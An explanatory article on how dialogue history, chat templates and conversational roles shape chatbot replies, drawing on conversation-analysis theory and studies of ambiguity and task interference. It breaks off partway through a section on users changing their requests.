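# How dialogue history and conversational roles cause chatbots to fail

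## How a chatbot reads a conversation

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with a person. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Each message from either party is called a turn, and the turns before the current message make up the dialogue history. The model receives that history again every time it replies, so earlier turns affect how the chatbot interprets a new message and what it answers, and many of its mistakes start with those earlier turns.

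In the first of two invented conversations, a student is revising for an astronomy test. The student types "Venus" and the assistant explains in a few sentences what Venus is. The student types "Saturn" and gets a similar explanation. The student says thanks, the assistant writes "Ready for the next one." and the student types "Mercury".

In the second conversation, a technician is giving the assistant entries for a laboratory's list of chemicals. The technician types "Acetone" and the assistant answers "Entry 1: acetone." The technician then types "Ethanol", which the assistant records as entry 2. The technician confirms that both are right, the assistant writes "Ready for the next one." and the technician types "Mercury".

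The last two turns are identical in both conversations, but the right replies differ. The student should get a short account of the planet, while the technician should get only "Entry 3: mercury." Even a paragraph about the metal would be wrong for the technician, who wanted a record rather than an explanation. The earlier turns therefore determine both what the word refers to and what the assistant should do with it.

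### From messages to a single text

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special marks), with no separate slot for each message, and continues that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide in the documentation of a software library for running such models, treats this as the main thing to understand about chatbots.

The program around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with its content and a role label that shows who wrote it. The usual labels are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for standing instructions, which mostly come at the top. A chat template is a set of rules for turning this list into one text. For the student's conversation, it writes a mark that opens a user message, then "Venus", a mark that closes the message, a mark that opens an assistant message,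 the explanation, and so on down to "Mercury".

Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chatbots that different teams built on the same underlying model. One template puts a pair of marks around each user message and leaves the assistant's messages unlabeled, while the other puts a speaker label before every message. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong marks. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists some of the choices a developer has to make, including how to represent the speaker and what to put between messages. Its team chose a single separator token where an earlier format had two, partly to save tokens and partly to avoid confusion when messages contain formatting marks. This variety complicates research on labels, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which tests what changes when the same words appear under a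 different label, had to document the exact marks for each model.

Some formats have more labels. OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models has five: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The tool label marks results from outside programs, such as a weather service. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, and finally assistant and tool messages.

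Before the model replies, the template in most formats adds the mark that opens an assistant message to the end of the text. Hugging Face notes that without this mark, the model may continue the user's message, since that is also a way to continue the text. For the student who typed "Mercury", the model might add words to the question instead of answering it. Some models do not use this final mark.

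### Predicting the next turn

The whole procedure fits in one expression. Write $u_1$ for the user's first turn, $a_1$ for the assistant's first turn, and so on. The model's reply at step $t$ depends on

$$p(a_t \mid u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, u_t)$$

$p$ is a probability, and the upright bar means "given". A possible reply, $a_t$, comes before the bar, followed by everything the model receives, which is each earlier turn by both parties, in order, and the current message $u_t$. If there is a system message, it goes before the earliest turn. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on long exchanges with language models, uses an equivalent expression with an extra term for material from outside the conversation, such as documents retrieved by a search.

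In the student's conversation "Mercury" is $u_4$ and "Ready for the next one." is $a_3$. The technician's conversation has the same $a_3$ and the same $u_4$. But $u_1$, $a_1$, $u_2$ and $a_2$ differ, so the expression has different things to the right of the bar and can assign quite different probabilities to the same reply. (How far the earlier turns shift the odds between the two readings is something one can calculate.)

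The model does not pick a whole reply in one go. It works token by token. If the reply consists of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, and $c_t$ stands for everything to the right of the bar, then

$$p(a_t \mid c_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid c_t, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the message. Because each probability depends on the text so far, the first few words of a reply strongly affect the rest. Once the assistant has written "Entry 3:", the name of the substance is by far the most likely continuation, and a lecture on planets has become very unlikely.

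The reply then becomes part of the input. For the next turn, the model works from $u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_t, a_t, u_{t+1}$, with its last answer now to the right of the bar. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI uses the same word for its text-generation requests. Both companies also offer to keep the conversation on their servers (at Anthropic the feature is still in beta), so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still processes the earlier turns, and OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input tokens in a chain of replies.

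The model can still receive less text than the user sees on the screen. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. Li and colleagues note that when a conversation outgrows this window, the software has to shorten the input, for instance by cutting old turns, summarising them, or storing them elsewhere and fetching them when they seem relevant. The model's earlier reasoning may also be missing. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and OpenAI advises developers who run gpt-oss to drop that reasoning from the history once the model has given its final answer, except where the model was calling tools.

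The history also makes follow-up questions possible. In OpenAI's guides, a user asks for 2 + 2 and then writes "What about 9 / 2?", and another asks for a joke and then writes "Explain why this is funny." Neither follow-up makes full sense alone, and the second can't be answered without the joke. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured how much real conversations depend on the history. They had four models answer later messages from chatbot logs with and without the earlier turns, and had a separate model, GPT-5, judge the replies. Deleting the whole history made the replies substantially worse. Yet a language model that sorted the user turns classed 36.4% as self-contained, meaning that a chatbot could answer them from the current message alone. The chatbot receives the history even with messages that don't need it.

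A chatbot's reply also affects later turns by changing what the user writes next. If the assistant had answered the technician with a paragraph on the metal, the technician would have typed a correction, and both the paragraph and the correction would have stayed in the history. Li and colleagues distinguish tests that use a fixed transcript from tests in which the next user turn depends on what the model has just written. Tests with a fixed transcript cannot capture how a reply changes the user's next message. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which altered the assistant's earlier turns and measured the results, found that a model's past output can either support or interfere with its later behaviour, depending on the model and the task.

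### What training teaches the model

A model learns to play the assistant's role in two stages. In pre-training, developers train it on a huge body of general text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In fine-tuning, they train the base model on conversations formatted with the chat template.

During fine-tuning the software scores the model's prediction of each token and adjusts the model to improve the score. The score, or loss, for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. In the version that matters here, the software adds up the loss over the assistant's tokens only:

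$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $A$ is the set of positions inside assistant turns. The user's words are still among the $y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}$ on which each prediction depends. The model thus learns to respond to them, but pays no penalty for failing to predict them. This is how training on assistant replies teaches one side of the exchange.

Developers can choose which parts of a conversation a model learns to predict during fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a common fine-tuning tool, offers assistant-only loss as an optional setting. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the fine-tuned models learn to predict only the assistant's reasoning and final answer, not the system or user message. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants of one model. The loss covers every assistant turn for the variant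 that answers directly, but only the last assistant turn for the variant that reasons first. Earlier turns, including the assistant's, then serve only as context. The team cut each conversation at successive assistant turns to get up to five training examples from it.

Such a model may still have learned something about users. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave chat models only the marker that opens a user message, and the models wrote a plausible user request. This worked even for models whose developers had left the user's text out of the loss. The team could only guess that these models had some implicit memory of the requests in their training data. The team built two large collections this way, and in one of them a Llama model labelled over half of the requests as seeking information. When the team extended the exchanges to several turns, the smaller model sometimes stopped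 writing as the user, and they had to add a system message to keep it in that role.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Flipping the Dialogue* by training models to write the user's turns instead of the assistant's. They compared models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On real user messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, an assistant model with 8 billion parameters scored 26.19 and their user model of the same size scored 5.60. The user model had an advantage there because it had trained on other WildChat conversations, but it also did better on a collection it had not trained on, scoring 14.92 to the assistant model's 40.25.

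The base model's results make this harder to interpret. It scored 98.29 on WildChat, far worse than the assistant model, so assistant training had evidently not damaged an existing ability to predict users. But the team got better user models by starting from a base model than from an assistant model, which suggests that assistant training pulls a model away from the way people write. The team concluded that base models are neutral and that further training can push them towards either the user's or the assistant's role.

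### Role labels and conversational roles

A conversational role is the part someone plays in an exchange, which neither the template nor the loss specifies. The student is an information seeker, who lacks information and tries to get it from the other party, and the assistant is the information provider. In the laboratory, the technician provides the information and the assistant records it. Yet both conversations have the same role labels, alternating between "user" and "assistant".

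The software gives each message a fixed role label, but a conversational role depends on what the parties write and can change from one turn to the next. If the assistant asked the technician "Metallic mercury or a mercury salt?", the assistant would be seeking information for one turn and the technician would be providing it, but their labels would stay the same. OpenAI's format also ranks instructions by label, placing a developer's above a user's regardless of who is asking and who is answering.

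The role label on a message does not prove who wrote it. Anthropic tells programmers that they may themselves write the earlier "assistant" messages in a request to Claude. A model can therefore receive messages labeled as its own that it never produced.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

People call a chatbot inconsistent for several reasons, and the word covers three different things.

A chatbot may reply differently to the same message depending on the conversation before it. This is appropriate in the two "Mercury" conversations, but it can also be a fault. Huang and colleagues found an example in their logs. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and some turns later asked for a different method by writing "use t-SNE instead". With its earlier answer in the history, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, causing a bug. The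 new code was correct when that answer was removed.

A chatbot may also give different replies to the same history. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Xu and colleagues relied on this randomness to collect millions of different requests by feeding in the same opening mark over and over. The variation is welcome in a tool that suggests birthday messages, but not in the technician's list.

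A third problem is contradiction within a conversation, which a single transcript is enough to show. Suppose the assistant records acetone as entry 1 but later, when the technician asks it to read back the list, gives ethanol instead. If the technician corrected the entry in the meantime, the change is right, but otherwise the two answers cannot both be true.

Confusing these leads to bad experiments. A researcher who runs two histories once each and gets two different replies cannot tell whether the history or the random draw made the difference. To find out, the researcher would need to run each history many times and compare how often each reply appears. A consistent chatbot can also be wrong. If it described the planet in both "Mercury" conversations, on every run, it would pass all three tests and still leave the technician without an entry.

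## How turns make one party the seeker and the other the provider of information

The student and the technician never state their roles, but within a few turns with the assistant it is clear which party has the information and which one wants it. Sociologists and linguists described how this works between people decades before large language models existed, and much of their account also fits written exchanges with a chatbot.

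### Questions, answers and informs

The simplest way to become the information seeker is to ask a question. People who ask "When does the library close?" present themselves as not knowing the closing time and treat the other person as knowing it. In *Epistemics*, an encyclopedia entry on knowledge in conversation, Heritage (2026) labels the party who lacks the information K− and the party who has it K+. The gap between them can come from professional training or different life experience, or simply from one person having just seen something the other missed.

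A question makes the person asked the provider of information, even if they can't answer it. If someone mistakes a library visitor for a librarian and asks when the library closes, the visitor is the provider until they explain that they don't work there.

Researchers who annotate conversations have a standard vocabulary for this, ISO 24617-2, which Bunt, Petukhova and Traum (2017) describe. Its basic unit is the dialogue act, a piece of communicative behaviour with a content, which is what the act is about, and a function, which is how the act changes what the addressee knows or believes once they understand it. In an inform, the speaker shares information they believe is correct. In a question, the speaker seeks information they assume the addressee has. In an answer, the speaker gives information they believe the addressee wants. "The library closes at eight" is an inform if a librarian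 announces it unprompted, and an answer if someone has just asked.

Annotators also link each answer to its question. DialogBank is a collection of annotated dialogues, and its guide to the standard, *ISO 24617-2*, calls these links indispensable for determining the content of a reply. The meaning of "Yes", for example, depends on the question. One turn can also contain several acts. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?", which combines positive feedback, thanks and a question.

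### Why a question makes an answer due

In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks described the adjacency pair, two utterances in which one speaker's turn calls for a certain kind of turn from the other. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. Their rule is that a speaker who has finished a recognisable first part should stop, and the other should produce the matching second part. They worked from recordings of natural conversations and mainly studied how people end them. Someone who says goodbye and leaves no room for a reply comes across as angry or brusque, which suggests that people treat the pair as a norm.

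The reply also shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. The student typed "Venus", with no verb or question mark, and the assistant treated it as a question by explaining what Venus is. The student could have objected but typed "Saturn" instead, which accepted the assistant's reading. From then on the student was the seeker and the assistant the provider, though neither had said so.

Schegloff and Sacks also argued that only an utterance's position, for example after a question, makes it an answer. Its sound, grammar and meaning are not enough. If a chatbot receives a message without the turn before it, it may therefore be impossible to tell what kind of act the message is.

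### Who is entitled to know

Wording alone does not determine who is seeking information and who is providing it. Heritage distinguishes epistemic status (who has access to a piece of knowledge and the right to speak about it) from epistemic stance (how speakers present their knowledge, including how certain they sound). The two usually agree, and *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds* (Heritage, 2013) describes linguistic form as a fairly reliable guide to what a speaker is doing. When status and stance disagree, status consistently takes precedence, according to *Epistemics in action* (Heritage, 2012).

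If a colleague tells the technician, "You finished the inventory last night," the statement works as a request for confirmation because the technician is the one who knows. The question "Do you know who called while you were out?" often introduces news that the speaker is about to deliver. Heritage adds that about 18% of the world's languages rely on intonation to mark questions, and that listeners can supplement this unreliable signal with their knowledge of who has the information.

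Some conversation analysts reject this. In a 2016 journal issue edited by Michael Lynch and Douglas Macbeth, critics called the approach "cognitivist" and said it relied on a hidden order that only the analyst could see. Heritage, who wrote one of the replies, considers the criticism refuted. The objection still has some practical force for chatbots, because a language model has only the text and must work out from earlier turns who is in a position to know, whereas two colleagues in a laboratory can see which of them is standing at the shelf.

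Status can also be split within a single request. If the technician asks "Which of these should I store apart?", the technician expects the assistant to know which chemicals react with each other, but only the technician can see what is on the shelf. Each party is K+ about half of the problem. (People also dispute who is entitled to know, and Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how chatbots respond when users do.)

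### Who controls the conversation

The party with the knowledge does not always decide where the conversation goes. Computer scientists working on conversational search, in which a person finds information by talking with a system, trace their theories to the Conversational Roles model, a scheme for generating information-seeking dialogues with a set of labels for what the parties do. Later theories expanded the system's role. In one, the system provides information and also draws out the user's preferences; another includes suggestions, explanations and interruptions. Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2021), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search*, object that such theories often rest on a handful of transcripts. The theories list what the parties can do, but a designer also needs to know how often each party does it.

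Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, measured which speaker controlled the dialogue. They applied rules that assign control by type of utterance to four sets of dialogues with 1,862 turns in total. Under these rules, the person who asks a question has control during both the question and its answer, so a seeker can be in control while knowing less than the provider.

In advisory dialogues, such as financial consultations and calls to technical support, the expert and the information seeker shared control almost equally. When the expert instead guided someone through a task, the expert had control about 90% of the time, giving instructions until the other person interrupted to ask for clarification. Walker and Whittaker attributed the difference to how people plan together. A caller with a tax problem has to supply the facts of the case, whereas someone assembling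 a machine mostly needs the next step.

### Measuring the roles in 150,000 transcripts

Walker and Whittaker analysed 24 transcripts by hand. Vakulenko and colleagues automated this kind of analysis and applied it to more than 150,000 transcripts from 16 datasets. Fifteen of the datasets were public, including support forums, film recommendations, casual chats and exchanges in which volunteers played the seeker. The private dataset contained 560 online interviews from 2010 in which professional librarians helped people find information.

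Their method, ConversationShape, splits turns into sentences. For each one it records who wrote it, how long it is, whether it takes the initiative, and which of the dialogue's recurring words it contains. Questions and requests count as initiative, and so do statements of need such as "I'm looking for a hotel." The method then compares the assistant with the seeker on four measures:

- Volume is how much each party writes.
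- Direction is how often each party takes the initiative.
- Information is how many of the recurring words each party introduced.
- Repetition is how often each party reuses words that the other introduced.

For direction, let $n$ be the number of sentences in the dialogue, and let $I_A$ and $I_S$ be the numbers in which the assistant and the seeker take the initiative. The score is

$$\Delta\text{Direction} = \frac{I_A/n - I_S/n}{I_A/n + I_S/n}$$

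It runs from −1, when only the seeker takes the initiative, to 1, when only the assistant does. At 0 they are even.

In an invented example, a reader writes "I'm looking for books on the Spanish Civil War." The librarian asks "Do you want histories or novels?" and the reader replies "Histories." The librarian asks "Do you read Spanish?" and the reader replies "No." The librarian then writes "There are four English histories on the second floor." The reader takes the initiative in one of the six sentences and the librarian in two:

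$$\Delta\text{Direction} = \frac{2/6 - 1/6}{2/6 + 1/6} = \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

If the librarian had answered the opening message at once, the score would have been −1. The other measures use the same comparison, and a dataset's score is the average over its dialogues. (In the paper's own worked example for volume, the assistant's average should be 26 characters, not 42, which lowers the score from 0.62 to about 0.46.)

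Six of the datasets show the range of results. Positive numbers mean the assistant did more, and negative numbers mean the seeker did.

| Dialogues | Volume | Direction | Information | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian interviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Microsoft support forum | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.70 |
| Interviews about taste in films | −0.35 | 0.87 | −0.17 | −0.59 |
| Casual chat between people | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
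| Spoken web search, volunteers | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The assistant wrote more than the seeker in most datasets. One exception was a chatroom for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where many questions went unanswered. The seeker asked more questions in most datasets, but librarians and support staff asked more than the people they were helping. The party who writes more does not always choose the topic. On the support forum, the assistants wrote most of the text, but the seekers introduced more of the words that were later repeated. The assistant also repeated more in most datasets, especially when someone needed information or had a task to complete. Vakulenko and colleagues treat repetition as a sign that one party is following up on the other's topic.

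They also counted how initiative passed between the parties, and sorted the datasets into three types. In Search dialogues, the seeker asks and the assistant answers. In Support dialogues, the assistant more often asks and the seeker responds. In Sharing dialogues, the two parties take the initiative about equally, as in casual chat. These types did not match the usual categories. Information-seeking dialogues appeared in all three, and a textbook collection that researchers had used as small talk fell under Search. The team found no structure that distinguished information-seeking dialogues from other dialogues.

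None of the public datasets matched the librarians' pattern. The volunteers who played assistants wrote less and asked fewer questions, so a system trained on their dialogues learns a more passive style. Vakulenko and colleagues concluded that designers should model their systems on professionals, who they say lead on all four measures. But the librarians' score for information rounds to zero, so they and the seekers contributed about equally to the topic. The study measured the form of the interviews, not whether people found what they needed, so it doesn't show how much the librarians' questions helped.

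The direction scores depend on a classifier that mainly distinguishes questions and commands from statements. In Heritage's terms, it detects stance and can miss requests that depend on status. When the team checked it against human labels for the spoken searches, 84% of its errors were failures to recognise initiative. One seeker clarified a request by saying "Yes that's that's twenty to twenty-four", which doesn't look like a question. Agreement with human labels was 0.8 out of 1 for the spoken searches but only 0.17 for a labelled part of the support forum. The team attributed the low forum score partly to annotators who had overlooked explicit requests. The contrast between librarians who ask and volunteers who mostly answer is large enough to be believable, but small differences between datasets mean little.

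### Roles that switch

A clarifying question reverses the roles of seeker and provider until the other party answers it. The librarian in the example asks two. The reader's opening message makes the librarian the provider, but only the reader knows which kind of book to look for and whether Spanish would do. Each question opens a new adjacency pair while the reader's request is still unanswered. The librarian answers that request in the last message.

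The roles can switch back within a single turn. One of the datasets consists of three-part exchanges: a user's question, a clarifying question, and the user's reply. In 31% of these exchanges, the user answered the clarifying question and asked something further in the same message, though Vakulenko and colleagues had expected only an answer. In the reply "yes and also how would i apply", for example, the user provides information with "yes" and then becomes the seeker again.

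Roles are steadier in conversations with chatbots. Ramnath and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the dialogue acts in conversations with at least four user turns, drawn from three collections. Users' turns contained a high share of questions and requests, while assistants' turns contained a high share of informs, offers and suggestions. Users changed their dialogue acts from one turn to the next about 70% of the time, but their roles did not necessarily change as often, because the count compares all the acts in each turn. For example, a user who asks questions in two consecutive turns and adds "thanks" to one of them has changed acts but is still the seeker in both.

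An assistant that has learned mainly to answer lacks the librarian's flexibility. The Wikipedia dialogues in the table are an extreme case, since their designers allowed only questions from the seeker and answers from the assistant. A model that learned the assistant's turns from them alone would have no examples of an assistant asking anything. The training method does not rule out questions, because a clarifying question counts towards the loss like any other assistant turn. Whether a model learns to ask depends on how often its training examples contain such questions, and chatbots in practice seldom ask. An assistant that only answers might have given the reader a list of the best histories of the Spanish Civil War, including several in a language the reader can't read.

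## How the history decides what an ambiguous message means

An ambiguous message has two or more plausible readings that call for different replies. The message "Mercury", for example, is ambiguous both in what it refers to and in what the assistant should do with it, and a chatbot can get one right and the other wrong.

### What can be unclear

The most familiar problem is a word that could refer to several things, such as a pronoun. In "put it on the table," a chatbot needs an earlier turn to work out what "it" refers to.

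A message can also leave words out. Japanese speakers often drop the object of a request and say only "pass", an omission linguists call zero anaphora. English speakers do something similar when they answer questions. *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues with the Precise ThingTalk Representation* (Campagna, Semnani and colleagues, 2020) includes a restaurant booking in which the agent asks "What day and time?" and the user replies "At 17:30 on Friday." Most of that request (to reserve a table at this restaurant) comes from earlier turns. In another version, the user answers the same question with "Nevermind" and asks for a hotel's postcode, so the agent has to drop the booking.

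Finally, it can be unclear what kind of act a message is. Suppose a user types "Paris". It is an answer if the assistant has just asked where the user wants to fly, and a question if the user has been typing city names and getting descriptions. It is an instruction if the assistant has written "Type a city to change the forecast", and material to record if the user is dictating a list of branch offices.

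Even a complete sentence can depend on the history, because a new request may or may not keep the conditions of the previous one. In the main example from Campagna and colleagues, a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then writes "Do you have anything with Indian food?" If the agent had said there were many cheap restaurants, the user probably wants an Indian one that is also cheap. If it had said there were none, the user has probably dropped the price condition and just wants Indian food.

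The team used this example to criticize the usual method of the time, which tracked a conversation as a list of details the user had mentioned, such as price and cuisine. Such a list can't distinguish the two cases. Their own notation, ThingTalk, therefore also stores the agent's last move and the results of earlier searches. A language model that receives the whole transcript already has this information but still has to use it correctly.

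### Weighing the history against the message

Probability theory has a standard way to combine what the history suggests with what the message suggests:

$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{message}, \text{history}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{reading}, \text{history}) \times P(\text{reading} \mid \text{history})$$

The last term, the prior, is the probability of a reading before the message arrives. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability that someone who meant this would have used these words. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one multiplies the two terms for each reading, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

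"Mercury" could mean "explain this" or "record this". Using invented numbers, suppose the prior probability of "explain" is 0.95 after the student's history and 0.10 after the technician's. A person who wants an explanation sends just a noun with probability 0.2, since many would write a full question, and a person dictating entries does so with probability 0.5.

| | Student | Technician |
|---|---|---|
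| "Explain": prior × likelihood | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| "Record": prior × likelihood | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Probability of "explain" | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "record" | 0.12 | 0.96 |

The bare noun favours "record" by 2.5 to 1 in both conversations, but the student's history outweighs it. A clearer message can also outweigh the history. If the technician types "What is mercury?", and this wording has a likelihood of 0.3 under "explain" and 0.001 under "record", the products are 0.03 and 0.0009, so "explain" has a probability of 0.97 despite the two earlier entries. The history should therefore matter most when the message is least informative.

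The prior also depends on who is writing. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that different users can mean different things by the same words, and that chatbots tuned to an average user adapt poorly to other users. The likelihood would also be different for a technician who always asks questions by typing bare nouns.

This calculation describes the inference a careful reader would make, but it doesn't show that language models make it. A model computes probabilities for tokens, and that procedure doesn't require a separate probability for the reading "explain". If a model chose between readings in proportion to these probabilities, about one in eight of its replies to the student would be a list entry. It makes more sense to act on the more likely reading every time, or to ask the student what they meant when the doubt is serious enough.

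### Changing the dialogue and keeping the instruction

An experimenter can test whether a model uses the history this way by keeping the message fixed and changing what comes before it. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) does this with instructions to a household robot. The model receives a photograph from the robot's point of view and an instruction in Japanese, and has to draw a box around the object the person means. Of the 480 items, 232 have ambiguous instructions. About half of these are ambiguous because of the scene, for example "pass me the mug" when two mugs are in view. The others are ambiguous because the wording contains a pronoun or leaves the object out.

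Each item also has a dialogue between the person and the robot. The team replaced or altered this dialogue in eleven ways and tested Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. They scored overlap, the area shared by the model's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. An overlap of at least 0.5 counted as correct. With the original dialogue, the average overlap on ambiguous instructions was 0.641.

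| What came before the ambiguous instruction | Change in overlap | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 0 | 69.4% |
| Original, then irrelevant turns | −0.014 | 67.2% |
| Original, with an irrelevant line after each turn | −0.024 | 66.4% |
| Robot's turns only | −0.024 | 66.4% |
| Turns in random order | −0.029 | 64.7% |
| Last two turns only | −0.043 | 62.9% |
| Turns in reverse order | −0.072 | 60.8% |
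| Person's turns only | −0.076 | 60.8% |
| First two turns only | −0.174 | 48.7% |
| Unrelated dialogue of the same length | −0.279 | 37.9% |
| No dialogue | −0.280 | 37.9% |
| Generic acknowledgements | −0.292 | 36.2% |

An unrelated dialogue of the same length was no better than none, so the benefit comes from the dialogue's content. The order of the turns mattered much less. None of the changes moved the average overlap by more than 0.02 on unambiguous instructions, as the formula would predict. The small differences at the top of the table are weak evidence, since two percentage points here amount to about five items.

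The model did better when given only the robot's turns than when given only the person's. One sample dialogue suggests why. The robot says it can see a black electronic device and asks whether that is the item, and the person answers "Exactly, that's the one I need." The description is in the robot's question, so the person's answer is of little use without it.

Dialogue helped far more with unclear wording than with unclear scenes. Accuracy rose by 60 percentage points when the instruction left out the object and by 43 when it used a pronoun, but by only 7 when the scene held several objects of the same kind and by 15 when several objects shared a described feature such as colour. Accuracy on the unclear scenes started higher, at just over 50%, because a guess between two mugs is often right. With the dialogue it reached 62% and 67%, close to the 64% for pronouns. The model was evidently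 better at using the conversation to fill a gap in a sentence than at matching a description in the conversation to one of two similar objects in a picture.

Even dialogues written not to identify the object raised accuracy, from 62% to 74%. The published totals imply that almost all of this gain came from ambiguous instructions, with about 14 more correct out of 58. Cecchinato and colleagues suggest that the dialogues contained helpful details about where things were. Some dialogues may also have pointed to the intended object by mistake, since GPT-5.1 drafted both the instructions and the dialogues, although two experienced annotators checked every item. All of the dialogue swaps used one model and one language.

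### When the task changes

In that experiment, a relevant history pointed to the right object. A history can also create a wrong expectation, such as when the technician finishes the list and asks for help with a letter. Ideally, the earlier turns would then have no effect.

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure this. The researchers filled the history with several rounds of one task, such as summarising news articles, and then asked the model to do a different one, such as answering an algebra question. The assistant's turns in the history contained correct answers, so the model's own earlier mistakes could not have caused any failures. The study covered five datasets and 15 switches between tasks, with four models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

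The effect of switching tasks varied by model and task. After six rounds of summarising, accuracy on algebra fell by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for Llama and 23% for Mistral, relative to the same questions with no history. After six rounds of judging whether film reviews were positive, accuracy on algebra fell by 13% for Llama but rose by 12% for Mistral. Accuracy on film reviews changed by less than 3% after a switch from another task, apart from a 5% drop for Llama after algebra.

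The percentage falls in algebra look larger than they are. The test had 99 questions with four options each, and Mistral got 21% right with no history, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its 23% relative fall amounts to about five questions. GPT-3.5's fall was smaller than the margin of error.

The team also proposed a measure that needs no correct answers. Let $u$ be the new message, $h$ the history, and $r^*$ the reply the model gives to $u$ when there is no history. The sensitivity to a switch is

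$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many messages and histories. If the history makes no difference, $\tau$ is 0. If it halves the probability of the original reply, the logarithm is about 0.69. The team could calculate $\tau$ only for Llama and Mistral, because OpenAI's models did not give them the necessary probabilities.

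A high $\tau$ means that the history changed the reply, but not necessarily that the reply got worse. The highest value in the main results, 31.5, was for Llama answering algebra questions after other algebra questions, with no switch and hardly any change in accuracy. Since $r^*$ is a whole reply, a change of wording can make it very improbable even when the chosen option stays the same.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues tried histories made of random, unrelated exchanges. These did not affect performance on the film reviews but did lower it on algebra, most of all for Llama. The team concluded that the change of task was the main cause of the losses. This is doubtful for Llama's algebra, because histories with no consistent task also lowered its performance.

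Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, changed the baseline to an equally long history from the same task, and used both text and images. After five rounds of text tasks, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after five rounds of the same image task, depending on the model. After image tasks, scores on text tasks were only 1% to 8% lower. The paper's opening example involves this less harmful switch from images to text. In it, an invented chatbot that has been captioning photographs can't name the capital of France because it is looking for an image.

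The baseline history comes from the same task and supplies worked examples, so part of the gap comes from the model lacking those examples rather than from harm caused by the switch. Part of it also comes from a change in style. After multiple-choice mathematics questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average answer to simple questions about pictures grew from 1.7 words to 3.7. In one case it wrote "Yes, the leaves are large" when the reference answer was "yes". A person would accept that answer, but software that needs a single word might not.

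Current models also do worse when other work interrupts a task. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that edit software with little supervision, on jobs they had to leave unfinished and return to later. On average, their completion rate was 11.5 percentage points lower on these jobs than on uninterrupted ones. The gap ranged from 6 points for GLM-5.3 to 15 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and agents with nearly the same uninterrupted score could differ by more than 8 points after a switch. The earlier experiments required models to ignore the history, but this task requires them to recover the right part of it.

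### When the user changes their mind

A user can also change what they want within a single task. The history then contains two incompatible requests, and the model has to infer which one still applies.

*Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025) built 8,001 dialogues of this kind from a collection about travel and restaurants. In one, the user asks for a college to visit, then corrects this to a park. Some turns later the user asks "What type of attraction am I interested in?" and the model should answer only "park". In the implicit version, the correction begins with a phrase such as "In fact" and states the new request. In the explicit version, it also rejects the old one, as in "Should have been park, not college."

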